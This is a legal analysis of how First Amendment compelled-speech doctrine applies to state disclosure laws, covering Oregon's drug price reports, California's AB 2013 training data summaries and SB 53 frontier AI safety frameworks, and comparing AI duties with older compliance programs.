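Political controversy hurt these reporting requirements most, but it matters whether only the subject is controversial or the required answer is too. The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae*, which supported California, argued that the climate laws don't force companies to give opinions on climate change. The majority agreed about Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, noting that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. Climate change is at least as politically divisive as content moderation, so a state can fairly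 argue that a number can be neutral even when its subject is divisive. By contrast, the conflict minerals rule failed in the D.C. Circuit partly because it required companies to adopt the government's moral language.

A disclosure law can fail in court even if it requires only facts. The counts of flagged posts in *X Corp.* were facts about the past, but companies had to sort the posts into the contested categories before reporting them. A forecast has the opposite problem, since it is a prediction rather than a fact even when its subject isn't political. California's best argument for requiring forecasts is that companies already tell investors about future risks in their securities filings, a comparison that a judge has applied to the climate reports. The argument is stronger for flood risk than for the risk of a future carbon tax, and it doesn't help much with private companies, which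 the climate laws also cover.

It can be hard to separate a company's own conduct from other people's. The emissions in the canning company's Scope 2 figure come from a power plant, but the majority still counted them as part of the company's operations, presumably because the company decides how much electricity to use. A state could make a similar argument about Scope 3, since a company also chooses its suppliers, but that wouldn't fix the problem of inaccurate data.

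The state wrote the questions for all five kinds of report, including the one that survived, so state-written questions aren't enough by themselves to invalidate a requirement. They weakened the state's case when the questions themselves were controversial, as with the six categories in AB 587. California tried to give companies some choice in their climate-risk reports. According to O'Melveny, its air regulator's draft checklist let them choose among several reporting frameworks, including a set of international sustainability disclosure standards. But companies still had to explain how climate change threatened their business. Courts have been more receptive to reports tied more narrowly to a product, including those in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* and *xAI v. Bonta*.

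## Product disclosures that have survived so far

Oregon makes drug companies explain large price increases, and California makes AI developers describe the data they used to train their models. Both laws require companies to disclose information about their own products that they would rather keep private. The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's law in 2025, and a federal judge refused to block California's in March 2026. Both laws could still be struck down, because PhRMA, a drug industry association, has asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon decision, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has appealed the California one.

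### Oregon's reports on drug prices

Oregon's Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act of 2018 covers drugs that cost at least $100 a month and have risen in price by 10 percent or more in a year. A company that raises a drug's list price from $200 to $230 a month, for example, must send a state agency figures on the drug's sales, costs and profit, and report the "factors that contributed to the price increase". The agency's rules originally required a narrative explanation of every major financial and nonfinancial factor in the decision. The agency posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure.

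The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) sued in 2019. The trial judge ruled for PhRMA, partly because Oregon had no data showing that the law would lower drug prices. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Judge Lucy Koh wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the speech claim.

### Telling an agency and telling customers

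Koh distinguished between two kinds of law. A *direct disclosure requirement* makes a business speak to its customers or the public, as when a city requires a health warning on soda advertisements. A *government reporting requirement* makes a business send information to an agency, which may then publish it.

PhRMA argued that both kinds face strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Oregon argued that a report to an agency should face strict scrutiny only if it makes the company take a political or ideological position. Koh thought Oregon's approach was sounder, and relied on two decisions from other appeals courts, *Sindel* and *Full Value Advisors*. Neither settled what happens when the agency publishes the reports, so she turned to *Riley*, the fundraising case, where the Supreme Court had said that the state could itself publish the financial forms fundraisers file.

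She also thought that the usual tests for commercial speech, which courts developed for advertising, fit reports to government agencies badly. These reports don't propose a sale, and companies file them because they have to. If judges applied the tests literally, a state could more easily make a company announce a price increase in every television commercial than disclose it in one annual filing. PhRMA's approach would also threaten Form 990, on which charities report their missions, income and highest salaries to the Internal Revenue Service. Charities aren't selling anything on that form, so the requirement to file it would probably face strict scrutiny.

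The Ninth Circuit's own 2024 decisions were the obstacle, because they applied strict scrutiny to reports on harm to children and on content moderation. Koh said both cases concerned subjective opinions on political issues. Bea answered that the earlier judges never used the words "political" or "ideological" about the child-safety reports and had applied the ordinary commercial speech tests. He was right about the wording, but those judges objected that businesses had to give opinions on "highly controversial issues of public concern".

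Koh concluded that Oregon would win under either approach, so she didn't adopt the state's. Her discussion therefore doesn't bind later judges. But it is the fullest defense of routine government reporting from any recent appeals court, and a state could cite it to defend requiring AI incident reports.

### Price explanations as commercial speech

Using PhRMA's stricter approach, Koh held that the drug reports are commercial speech. They contain economic information about particular products on the market, and she thought that information has no meaning apart from their sale. Hardly anyone would discuss a drug's distribution costs if nobody sold the drug, whereas people argue about what counts as hate speech whether or not a social media company has a policy on it.

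PhRMA objected that a company's reasons for a price are opinions. Koh replied that a company only has to report which factors it considered, which is a matter of historical fact, and that it can attribute the price to taxes, research costs or regulation. Oregon's lawyer had told the court that "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would suffice as an answer.

The law then passed intermediate scrutiny, so Koh didn't decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied. She found that Oregon had a substantial interest in helping buyers who know much less than manufacturers do. The state is one of those buyers, and it spent more than $1.3 billion in 2022 on drugs for people in its Medicaid and children's health programs. Oregon had promised only to give buyers more leverage in negotiations, not to lower prices, and Koh considered it common sense that publishing price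 information would give them that leverage.

This standard of proof is much easier to meet than the one the D.C. Circuit used in the conflict minerals case. Koh did mention a figure from a group supporting Oregon. The group reported that the number of drugs in Vermont with price increases large enough to trigger a report fell by 79 percent in the four years after Vermont passed a similar law. Publicity may have restrained prices, or companies may have learned to stay just below the threshold.

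### What Bea would have struck down

Bea accepted part of Oregon's list and would have applied strict scrutiny to the rest, which he called disclosure of pricing strategy.

| Probably constitutional, in Bea's view | Subject to strict scrutiny, in Bea's view |
|---|---|
| The drug's price and its increase over the past year | The factors that contributed to the increase |
| How long the drug has been on the market | Any generic version on sale |
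| Total sales revenue | Profit from the drug |
| Introductory price and increases over five years | Costs of making, marketing and distributing it |
| The ten highest prices paid abroad | Research costs paid with public money |

He wrote that a person buying a Ford pickup doesn't expect the dealer to reveal management's tariff forecasts or its views on competitors. He also rejected Koh's distinction between history and opinion, because the social media companies in *X Corp.* won even though they only had to report policies they already had. Drug prices are political as well. In a Gallup poll before the 2024 election, 47 percent of respondents called reducing drug costs the most important issue for their vote or one of the most important. He feared that states would avoid strict scrutiny by turning direct disclosure requirements into government reporting requirements.

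Bea's argument is strongest against the narrative explanation. "Nonfinancial factors" could include executives' private guess about how large an increase the public will tolerate, and a three-item list meets Oregon's requirement only if it is the true explanation. His argument is weaker against cost and profit figures, which are numbers about the company's past.

While the appeal was pending, Oregon's agency eased the hardest requirement by changing its rule to ask companies for the narrative "voluntarily". The statute still requires them to report the contributing factors.

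### The petition in *O'Day*

In February 2026, PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the Ninth Circuit had used the wrong standard for compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026). The case is now named for the Oregon agency's new director, Sean O'Day. Oregon waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, according to the docket in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026).

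On June 22 the justices invited the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before them, to say whether they should hear the case. Morgan (2026) explains in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that they do this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each term. Morgan works for the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, but he is surely right that the request shows some interest. As of early December 2026, the Solicitor General doesn't appear to have filed a brief, and the Court doesn't appear to have acted on the petition. Oregon's change to its rule might make the case less attractive to justices who want to decide whether a state can require a narrative.

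### California's training data summary

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover the data's sources, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). An illustrator could learn from it that a developer used a certain image collection, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works, as Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) points out.

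xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported the ruling that day). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not declare the law constitutional. xAI can still win the case with better evidence or a different reading of the law.

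AB 2013 is a direct disclosure requirement because developers must post the training data summary themselves. Koh's sympathetic discussion of reports to agencies therefore doesn't help California, which has to show that the summary is commercial speech. That is a little harder than it was for Oregon, because a price is a term of the sale and training data is more like an ingredient. Still, courts have treated country-of-origin labels on meat as commercial speech, and a dataset's source is fairly similar.

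The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. It had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and apparently none by early December. The judges have to follow *Stolfi* unless the Supreme Court or a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit overrules it.

### xAI's argument for silence

xAI also filed a brief supporting PhRMA at the Supreme Court. In it, Burnham, Mehes, Nickas and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner*, make three main points.

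The first argument is that the First Amendment protects a company's silence as much as its speech, even about plain facts. xAI says its mix of training data sets its models apart, so disclosing it would give competitors an advantage. The lawyers argue that the Ninth Circuit would surely have applied strict scrutiny if Oregon had banned drug companies from explaining their prices, so it should do the same when the state requires an explanation. They rely on *Riley*, but the passage they quote equates compelled speech with compelled silence only for "fully protected expression", and the parties dispute whether these disclosures are fully protected.

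Second, the lawyers argue that commercial speech means speech that does no more than propose a transaction. On this view, the lenient tests apply only when a company has chosen to advertise or sell, because a silent company proposes no transaction. This argument has real force because the Supreme Court has never applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. However, the lawyers support their claim that courts have never used the relaxed test for compelled speech by quoting a Sixth Circuit decision that the Supreme Court later vacated.

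Finally, they argue that *Stolfi* sets no limit on what a state can make companies disclose. Almost any fact about a company could interest some customer, including how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag or how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work. If the state's goal is to inform buyers, requiring disclosure will always advance it. They quote Brett Kavanaugh's warning, written before he joined the Supreme Court, that there would be "no end to the information that states could require manufacturers to disclose". He wrote this in the meat labeling case, though he voted to uphold the labels.

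Koh tried to set a limit by requiring a close tie to the sale of a product and saying that consumer curiosity alone isn't enough. The Ninth Circuit has since shown that the limit can matter, finding in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* that supply-chain emissions were too loosely tied to a company's own business. The bankers' hours would probably be too loosely tied as well. But xAI is right that the boundary is hard to predict, and the Hermès example could easily meet the requirement.

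### The case for disclosure

California told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, supports the state. Support from such a group may carry some weight with judges. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. In its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute also says such laws help people decide "as both consumers and citizens". The reference to consumers supports treating the summary as commercial speech, but xAI could reply that information for citizens serves public debate and so isn't commercial.

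Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed another brief for California, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which also supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret. CAIDP adds in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. That suggests a developer can write a summary without ruining its business, although those companies may have less to hide or be less willing to go to court.

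### Trade secrets and *Monsanto*

PhRMA and xAI also rely on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret can be property, and publishing it can destroy its value. PhRMA wanted a court to declare that Oregon must pay whenever it publishes a trade secret.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had to give confidential data to EPA to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court asked mainly whether the company could reasonably have expected EPA to keep the data secret, and its answer depended on when Monsanto submitted the data.

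| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing about disclosure | No, because the industry was already heavily regulated |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | EPA could not disclose trade secrets | Yes, because the law had promised confidentiality |
| After the 1978 amendments | EPA could disclose health, safety and environmental data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms |

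Koh compared Oregon's law to the period after 1978 because it warns companies that the state may publish their secrets when the public interest requires it. PhRMA replied that Monsanto had received a registration in exchange for its data, while selling a lawful drug is not a benefit the state grants. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument about an exchange in a 2015 case over the government's taking of part of farmers' raisin crops. Koh thought access to a heavily regulated drug market was closer to Monsanto's registration.

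PhRMA had also challenged the law on its face, so it had to show that *every* disclosure would be a taking. Koh found that a state might publish only part of a secret dataset and leave most of its value intact. Bea agreed that the takings claim failed, because Oregon law has long had a public-interest exception. The agency had never published a claimed secret, although PhRMA counted more than 10,500 secrecy claims by December 2023.

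xAI's lawyers answer that disclosure destroys a trade secret completely, so courts should treat it as an automatic taking. They read *Monsanto* as proof that a company in a heavily regulated industry can still expect confidentiality. That is true of the middle period, but they don't mention that Monsanto lost on the data it submitted after 1978.

xAI has a better argument about its own industry. California told Bernal that the company should have expected more regulation even though generative AI is new. Congress began regulating drugs in 1906, while xAI dates only from 2023 and California enacted AB 2013 the next year. xAI could fairly say that it had no warning about data it collected before then. Bernal's denial of the injunction means that he wasn't persuaded by the takings claim either, at least at this stage. xAI would still have to show that a high-level summary gives away something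 valuable, which is harder than showing that the full datasets are secret.

SB 53 should largely avoid this dispute, because it lets developers redact trade secrets from their published safety frameworks.

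## Which AI duties match the older programs and which do not

Banks, hospitals and chemical plants have had to write compliance programs for decades, and hardly anyone has challenged that requirement under the First Amendment. A state defending an AI law will argue that this history shows the amendment doesn't cover such duties, and a developer will answer that no one ever asked a court to decide the question.

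### Why nobody sued

For part of that history, companies had no First Amendment claim to bring, because commercial speech was unprotected until 1976 (Amanda Shanor, *The New Lochner*, 2016). The bankers who challenged the Bank Secrecy Act did not argue that their records were compelled speech, but the Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, so their silence is poor evidence of how that argument would fare today.

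The later absence of First Amendment challenges to compliance programs is better evidence. Shanor cites research by the law professor John Coates showing that speech claims by businesses have multiplied since the mid-1970s. Companies challenged rules on meat labels, tobacco, prescription drugs, credit cards and insurance, often with some of the country's best-known Supreme Court lawyers. During the same decades, OSHA began requiring hazard analyses, FDA adopted design controls and HHS issued the HIPAA Security Rule. If those lawyers had thought a duty to write an internal program was vulnerable, one of them would probably have challenged it.

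On the other hand, many of those suits were about words that customers would see, which can reduce sales. Internal manuals rarely reduce sales, so companies have less reason to sue over them. Such a suit would also have looked far-fetched before *NIFLA* strengthened the compelled speech rules in 2018.

Shanor gives a reason to expect more such claims now. She argues that since the 1980s governments have moved from direct commands toward lighter rules that work through information, partly because business groups pushed for them. President Obama, for example, told agencies to consider disclosure requirements as an alternative to direct regulation. But these lighter rules look more like regulations of speech. A state that banned the release of any model above a certain danger score would be regulating conduct, while one that asked developers to describe how they make that decision would be regulating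 words. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes a brief that defends disclosure laws as the "lightest touch" way to regulate AI. That is a good political argument, but on Shanor's account, relying on disclosure instead of direct commands also exposes such laws to a First Amendment challenge.

Her title refers to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract. Genevieve Lakier, another law professor, explains that critics who invoke *Lochner* usually mean that courts now overprotect advertising, corporate speech and other profit-seeking expression. In *The Early Years of First Amendment Lochnerism* (2016), Kessler adds that this worry has a long history. He calls the tradition of economically neutral First Amendment enforcement "illusory" and advises critics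 to present themselves as reformers. A state's lawyer would find that advice hard to use, because judges respond better to appeals to settled practice than to calls for reform.

People who favor broader protection draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of scrutiny. A Federalist Society paper observes that the SEC routinely regulates speech yet has avoided significant First Amendment scrutiny, and it treats this as a puzzle, not as proof that the SEC is exempt. *The Right Not to Speak* (Calvert 2026) argues that states probably violate the First Amendment when they make social media platforms display warnings about the platforms' supposed dangers. Those warnings are much easier to challenge than a mandated company manual, because the state writes them and users have to see them.

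Each side accuses the other of having no limiting principle. Shanor says the business view could undo nearly any regulation, because almost everything people do involves communication. xAI's lawyers say the Ninth Circuit's view would let a state require disclosure of any fact that might interest a customer. Both complaints have some force, which is a reason to examine each duty separately.

In *First Amendment Coverage*, Shanor (2018) argues that coverage depends on whether shared social norms make the effects of the speech clear, rather than on the line between speech and conduct. Those effects are less likely to be clear when the audience is diverse. This would explain why courts have historically treated contracts, perjury and tax returns as outside the amendment.

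A bank and its examiner both know what an anti-money-laundering manual is for. But an AI safety framework posted on a public website reaches rivals, journalists, investors and voters, who disagree about what AI risk means. On Shanor's theory, the decades that older compliance programs have gone without a challenge support the duty to write a plan for a regulator but give little support to the duty to publish one. No court has adopted her theory, though it fits the results in *Sindel*, *Full Value Advisors* and *NIFLA* well.

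### What counts as a tradition

The Supreme Court has increasingly looked for historical support in speech cases. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), it refused to weigh the value of animal cruelty videos against their harm in order to create a new category of unprotected speech. It left room for courts to recognize additional categories only if the law had historically left that speech unprotected.

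*Vidal v. Elster* (2024) is more useful to a state. Steve Elster wanted to register "Trump too small" as a trademark, but federal law bars registering a living person's name without consent. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for five justices on this point, upheld the rule because restrictions on names had long existed alongside trademark rights. The other four agreed with the result, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected to resting the decision on history alone. The case shows that a content-based rule can survive because of its long history. But it involved a government registration system, and *Chiles* has since shown that the Court may dismiss a practice dating from the 1970s as recent.

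A state would therefore want a precedent older than compliance programs. In 1789, the First Congress required ship captains arriving from abroad to give customs officers a written manifest of their cargo. That is strong precedent for making a business report facts to an official, but the captains did not have to predict anything or publish the manifest.

Common-law duties to warn come closer to a risk assessment. *First Amendment Imperialism and the Constitutionalization of Tort Liability* gives the examples of a landowner who must warn visitors about hidden dangers and a doctor who must disclose a treatment's risks. It recognizes that liability for failing to warn regulates speech. A developer could answer that a published framework addresses everyone, while the landowner warns someone about to cross the property.

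xAI has already conceded something here. In a footnote to its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner*, its lawyers accept that health and safety warnings may qualify for *Zauderer* review because of their "historical pedigree". They wrote "may", and they would surely deny that a framework is a warning. But California could quote the footnote if xAI sued over SB 53.

### The duties side by side

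No court has ruled on any of the duties in this table, so the last column is an estimate.

| AI duty | Closest older program | Strongest match | Strongest difference | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a framework | Bank anti-money-laundering program | A written plan for controlling the firm's own risks | Regulators can fault a bank's plan as inadequate | Rational basis if the writing is incidental to developing models, otherwise strict scrutiny |
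| Follow the framework | Investment adviser compliance rule | The firm must carry out policies it wrote | The adviser's policies must be reasonably designed | Rational basis |
| Secure model weights | HIPAA Security Rule | Access limits, monitoring and response to theft | No "reasonable and appropriate" standard | Rational basis |
| Report critical safety incidents | Suspicious activity reports | A short deadline and a confidential government reader | One category requires a judgment about increased catastrophic risk | Lenient review, as in *Sindel* |
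| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Chemical plants' filings with EPA | A risk estimate sent to officials | EPA supplies many of the assumptions | Disputed, with a real chance of strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit |
| File an ownership statement | Corporate Transparency Act reports | Names and contacts | The filing is a condition of operating | Lenient review |
| Publish basic facts about a model | Oregon's drug price reports | Facts about a product on the market | The developer posts the facts itself | Intermediate scrutiny or *Zauderer* |
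| Publish the framework | Public companies' reports on their accounting controls | A public statement about internal controls | Its main purpose is public safety, not informing investors | Intermediate or strict scrutiny |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Off-site consequence analysis | A forecast of harm to outsiders | The law restricts officials' release of EPA's worst-case estimates | Strict scrutiny is a serious possibility |
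| Hire an auditor and publish a summary | Audits of accounting controls | An outsider checks the firm's controls | Accounting has established standards and licensed auditors | Rational basis for the audit, a harder test for publication |

The older programs give good support to the duties to maintain internal security and report events confidentially. They also support the duty to follow a framework, although a developer will argue that this duty can't be separated from the compelled document that defines it. If a court struck down the requirement to write a framework, it would have to decide whether the law could still hold a company to one it had published voluntarily.

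Even a duty to disclose basic facts could be struck down. Judge Bernal left California's training data law in force, but he said that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case develops, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold.

The audit is an odd case because a developer must publish a summary of someone else's conclusions about it, which may be more objectionable than describing its own methods. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told Illinois lawmakers that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as Akerman reports. That overstates the problem when the question is whether the developer ran a promised test, but it is a fair objection when the developer promised "appropriate" safeguards, because two honest auditors could disagree about what is appropriate.

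### Sorting a published framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, published months before California passed SB 53, shows how much these documents mix different kinds of statement. The table paraphrases parts of it, along with a prediction from OpenAI's February 2025 system card for deep research, a tool that investigates questions online.

| What OpenAI published | Kind of statement |
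|---|---|
| An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders | Fact |
| The company tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Fact about a policy, resting on a judgment about which dangers matter most |
| A model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before release | Commitment, with a judgment inside the word "sufficient" |
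| Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Value judgment |
| OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Conditional commitment, plus a judgment about competition |
| Models will soon be able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats | Forecast |

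Most of these statements fit more than one category. Under *X Corp.*, a developer could argue that even its list of tracked dangers is an opinion about policy. The state would answer that the list describes what the company tests, much as a restaurant's cleaning schedule describes what its staff clean.

The definition of severe harm is a subtler problem. OpenAI's own document set the threshold at thousands of casualties, but the state laws set it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so they make the company address harms it had not treated as severe. This is a form of state framing, though a casualty count is far less ideological than a definition of hate speech.

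The commitments are the easiest part to defend. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy. A site also breaks the law if it violates its own policy knowingly, or negligently and materially. SB 53 has nearly the same structure, in that a company describes its practices in its own words and the state holds it to them. But privacy policies are written for people deciding whether to use a site, and they don't have to predict disasters.

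### A forecast in dispute

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI development, which is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended filing for its stock offering on November 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

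METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, reviewed the company's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration. METR estimated on November 5 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its publication could speed up other developers.

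A challenger could use this episode to argue that risk reports aren't "purely factual". Two well-informed organizations disagreed about how fast the same company's technology was improving, and outsiders couldn't see much of the evidence. But METR's disagreement with Anthropic was technical, not political, and later results can show whose estimate was better.

The episode also shows why a state might want the reports. Without a published assessment, METR would have had nothing to correct in public.

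### Whether the climate-risk ruling reaches AI

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit objected that California's climate-risk law made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question", as WilmerHale quotes it. A developer challenging SB 53 would say the same about catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. Deciding when that risk is low enough to release the model is a judgment about how the company should run its business, and the court objected to the same kind of judgment in the climate reports.

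To argue that a required disclosure is controversial, the developer wouldn't need to show that AI risk divides the political parties. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe cases in which courts found required cancer warnings controversial because scientists disagreed about the danger. Those warnings concerned acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller. The two also note, however, that the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about cell phone radiation in 2019. They suggest that judges are more wary of disclosures that portray a product as harmful than of those that explain how it works. A framework mostly describes how the developer works, but a risk assessment can easily portray the product as harmful.

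California found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. That finding could hurt the state's case under strict scrutiny, because the climate ruling treated voluntary reporting as a less restrictive alternative. California would answer that it also found gaps in what the developers published.

The state's strongest basis for distinguishing AI safety reports from climate-risk reports is their subject. A tomato canner writing a climate-risk report predicts how the weather, legislators and courts will affect the company, while an AI developer assesses how its own product might affect other people. The developer also has the model, the test results and the power to delay the release, so its report is more like a manufacturer's hazard warning than a forecast of public policy.

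Akerman contrasts Illinois's law with California's content moderation reports, arguing that nobody seems to dispute the importance of having a policy against catastrophic risks. This overlooks disagreement about the risks themselves. The laws make developers address loss of control, and people who accept that a developer should have a policy can still disagree sharply about whether loss of control is a realistic danger.

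The climate ruling probably threatens the summaries of risk assessments more than the framework. A court could uphold a requirement to publish the date and score of a weapons-capability test and the developer's threshold, but block a requirement to publish a conclusion about the remaining danger. The Ninth Circuit didn't divide the climate-risk reports this way, though it did distinguish between kinds of emissions figures.

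### Products that produce expression

Developers could argue that every comparison with the older programs is suspect because a language model produces sentences, while a chemical plant makes chlorine. A rule about how a company trains a chatbot might resemble a rule about how a newspaper edits its articles.

A federal court in Florida considered part of this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users talk with chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed. She allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

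Conway drew on Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had asked whether a platform's use of AI to remove posts would still reflect a human's expressive choice. The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. It is a cautious decision by one trial judge, and a later court with a fuller record could easily disagree. A developer that writes detailed instructions about its model's character and values has a better claim to be expressing something than Character Technologies had.

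A ruling that model output is speech would not by itself exempt AI developers from regulation. Newspapers publish speech, and they still have to file tax returns and keep their printing presses from injuring workers. But the Supreme Court is suspicious of laws that single out the press. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. AI developers could compare themselves to those newspapers, since the frontier laws cover perhaps a dozen companies. The state would reply that it selected them by computing power and revenue because more powerful models are more dangerous, and that neither measure depends on the content of a model's output.

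How closely an AI duty matches the older programs also depends on the type of risk. Loss of control and autonomous cyberattacks involve a model's actions, but expert-level help with a weapon is usually text, so a framework covering it must explain which answers the developer will block. A challenger would compare that requirement to the child-safety assessments that the Ninth Circuit blocked.

Weapons instructions are a much safer subject for regulation. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, although the publisher had conceded for purposes of the motion that it intended to help criminals. AI developers intend the opposite, but the state is asking them to explain how they prevent such instructions, not trying to hold them liable for the text.

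### Discretion and retaliation

An official who dislikes a company's views could use a vague safety law to punish it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group made a similar accusation against Maria Vullo, saying that she had pressured banks and insurers to cut ties with it while she was head of New York's Department of Financial Services. The Goldwater Institute (2024) urged the Court to hear such claims, describing selective enforcement of regulatory infractions and official guidance that treated serving the group as a "reputational risk". The Supreme Court unanimously held that the group had stated a valid First Amendment claim. On remand, the Second Circuit held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough at the time.

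New York has put its new AI office in the same department. A developer's lawyer will certainly mention this, though it doesn't suggest that today's officials would misuse the office.

The AI laws give officials fewer powers than a bank regulator has. Officials can't revoke a license or order a model withdrawn, and an attorney general has to go to court to collect a penalty. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a mayor's nearly unlimited discretion over newspaper-rack permits without first being refused a permit. That rule protects people who need an official's permission to speak, so it would fit a licensing system for chatbots much better than it fits SB 53.

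An attorney general still has discretion over details, such as whether a redaction was necessary or a framework is detailed enough. Akerman notes that the Illinois law does not define several terms, including "materially contribute" and "meaningful human oversight". With so few companies covered, a developer would also struggle to prove selective enforcement by pointing to a similar rival that the state left alone.

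Clearer standards would reduce this danger, whereas a power to approve or reject frameworks would give an official another way to punish a critic.

### Drafting choices

A legislature that wants safety information can ask for it in ways that carry different legal risks.

The safest duty is a confidential filing, which makes the dispute less like *NIFLA* and more like *Sindel* and *Full Value Advisors*. It could still fail in the Ninth Circuit, which rejected confidential assessments of harm to children. Confidentiality would also prevent rivals, journalists and outside evaluators from comparing a developer's promises with its behavior, so the agency would need enough experts to do that itself. The agency would also need better security than California had for its charity donor lists.

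Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislatures to ask for facts rather than judgments and to connect those facts to a product and its users. A law could require a list of the tests a developer ran, the dates, the scores, who ran them, and whether any score crossed the developer's own threshold, instead of a summary of catastrophic risk. A judge could more easily call that list factual. But a score means little to most readers without an explanation, and a developer that must publish every result has a reason to run fewer tests. Requiring certain tests would address that incentive, but it would also require the technical rules that legislators have tried to avoid.

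Letting developers use their own terms is also prudent. In February 2026, a federal judge in Texas blocked a food warning that claimed to give the views of regulators in four foreign jurisdictions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Beverage Association v. Paxton*. The judge found that *Zauderer* didn't apply. The AI laws don't prescribe any such message. Their drafters could go further and let a developer say that it considers a listed risk unrealistic, and explain why, without violating the law. The public would then at least learn which companies take which dangers seriously. But frameworks written in different terms are hard to compare, and a company could choose terms that hide its weaknesses.

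A legislature can separate publication from the other duties. The AI laws have general severability clauses, but SB 53 makes severance harder than necessary by requiring a large developer, in one sentence, to write, implement, comply with and publish its framework. A court could still delete the words about publication and leave a grammatical sentence. A challenger would reply that transparency was the law's main purpose, citing its title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

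Deleting those words would also leave a gap, because SB 53 doesn't otherwise require developers to send their frameworks to the state. The attorney general could end up enforcing promises that nobody outside the company had seen. California could fix this by adding a sentence that requires developers to file their frameworks confidentially if a court blocks publication.
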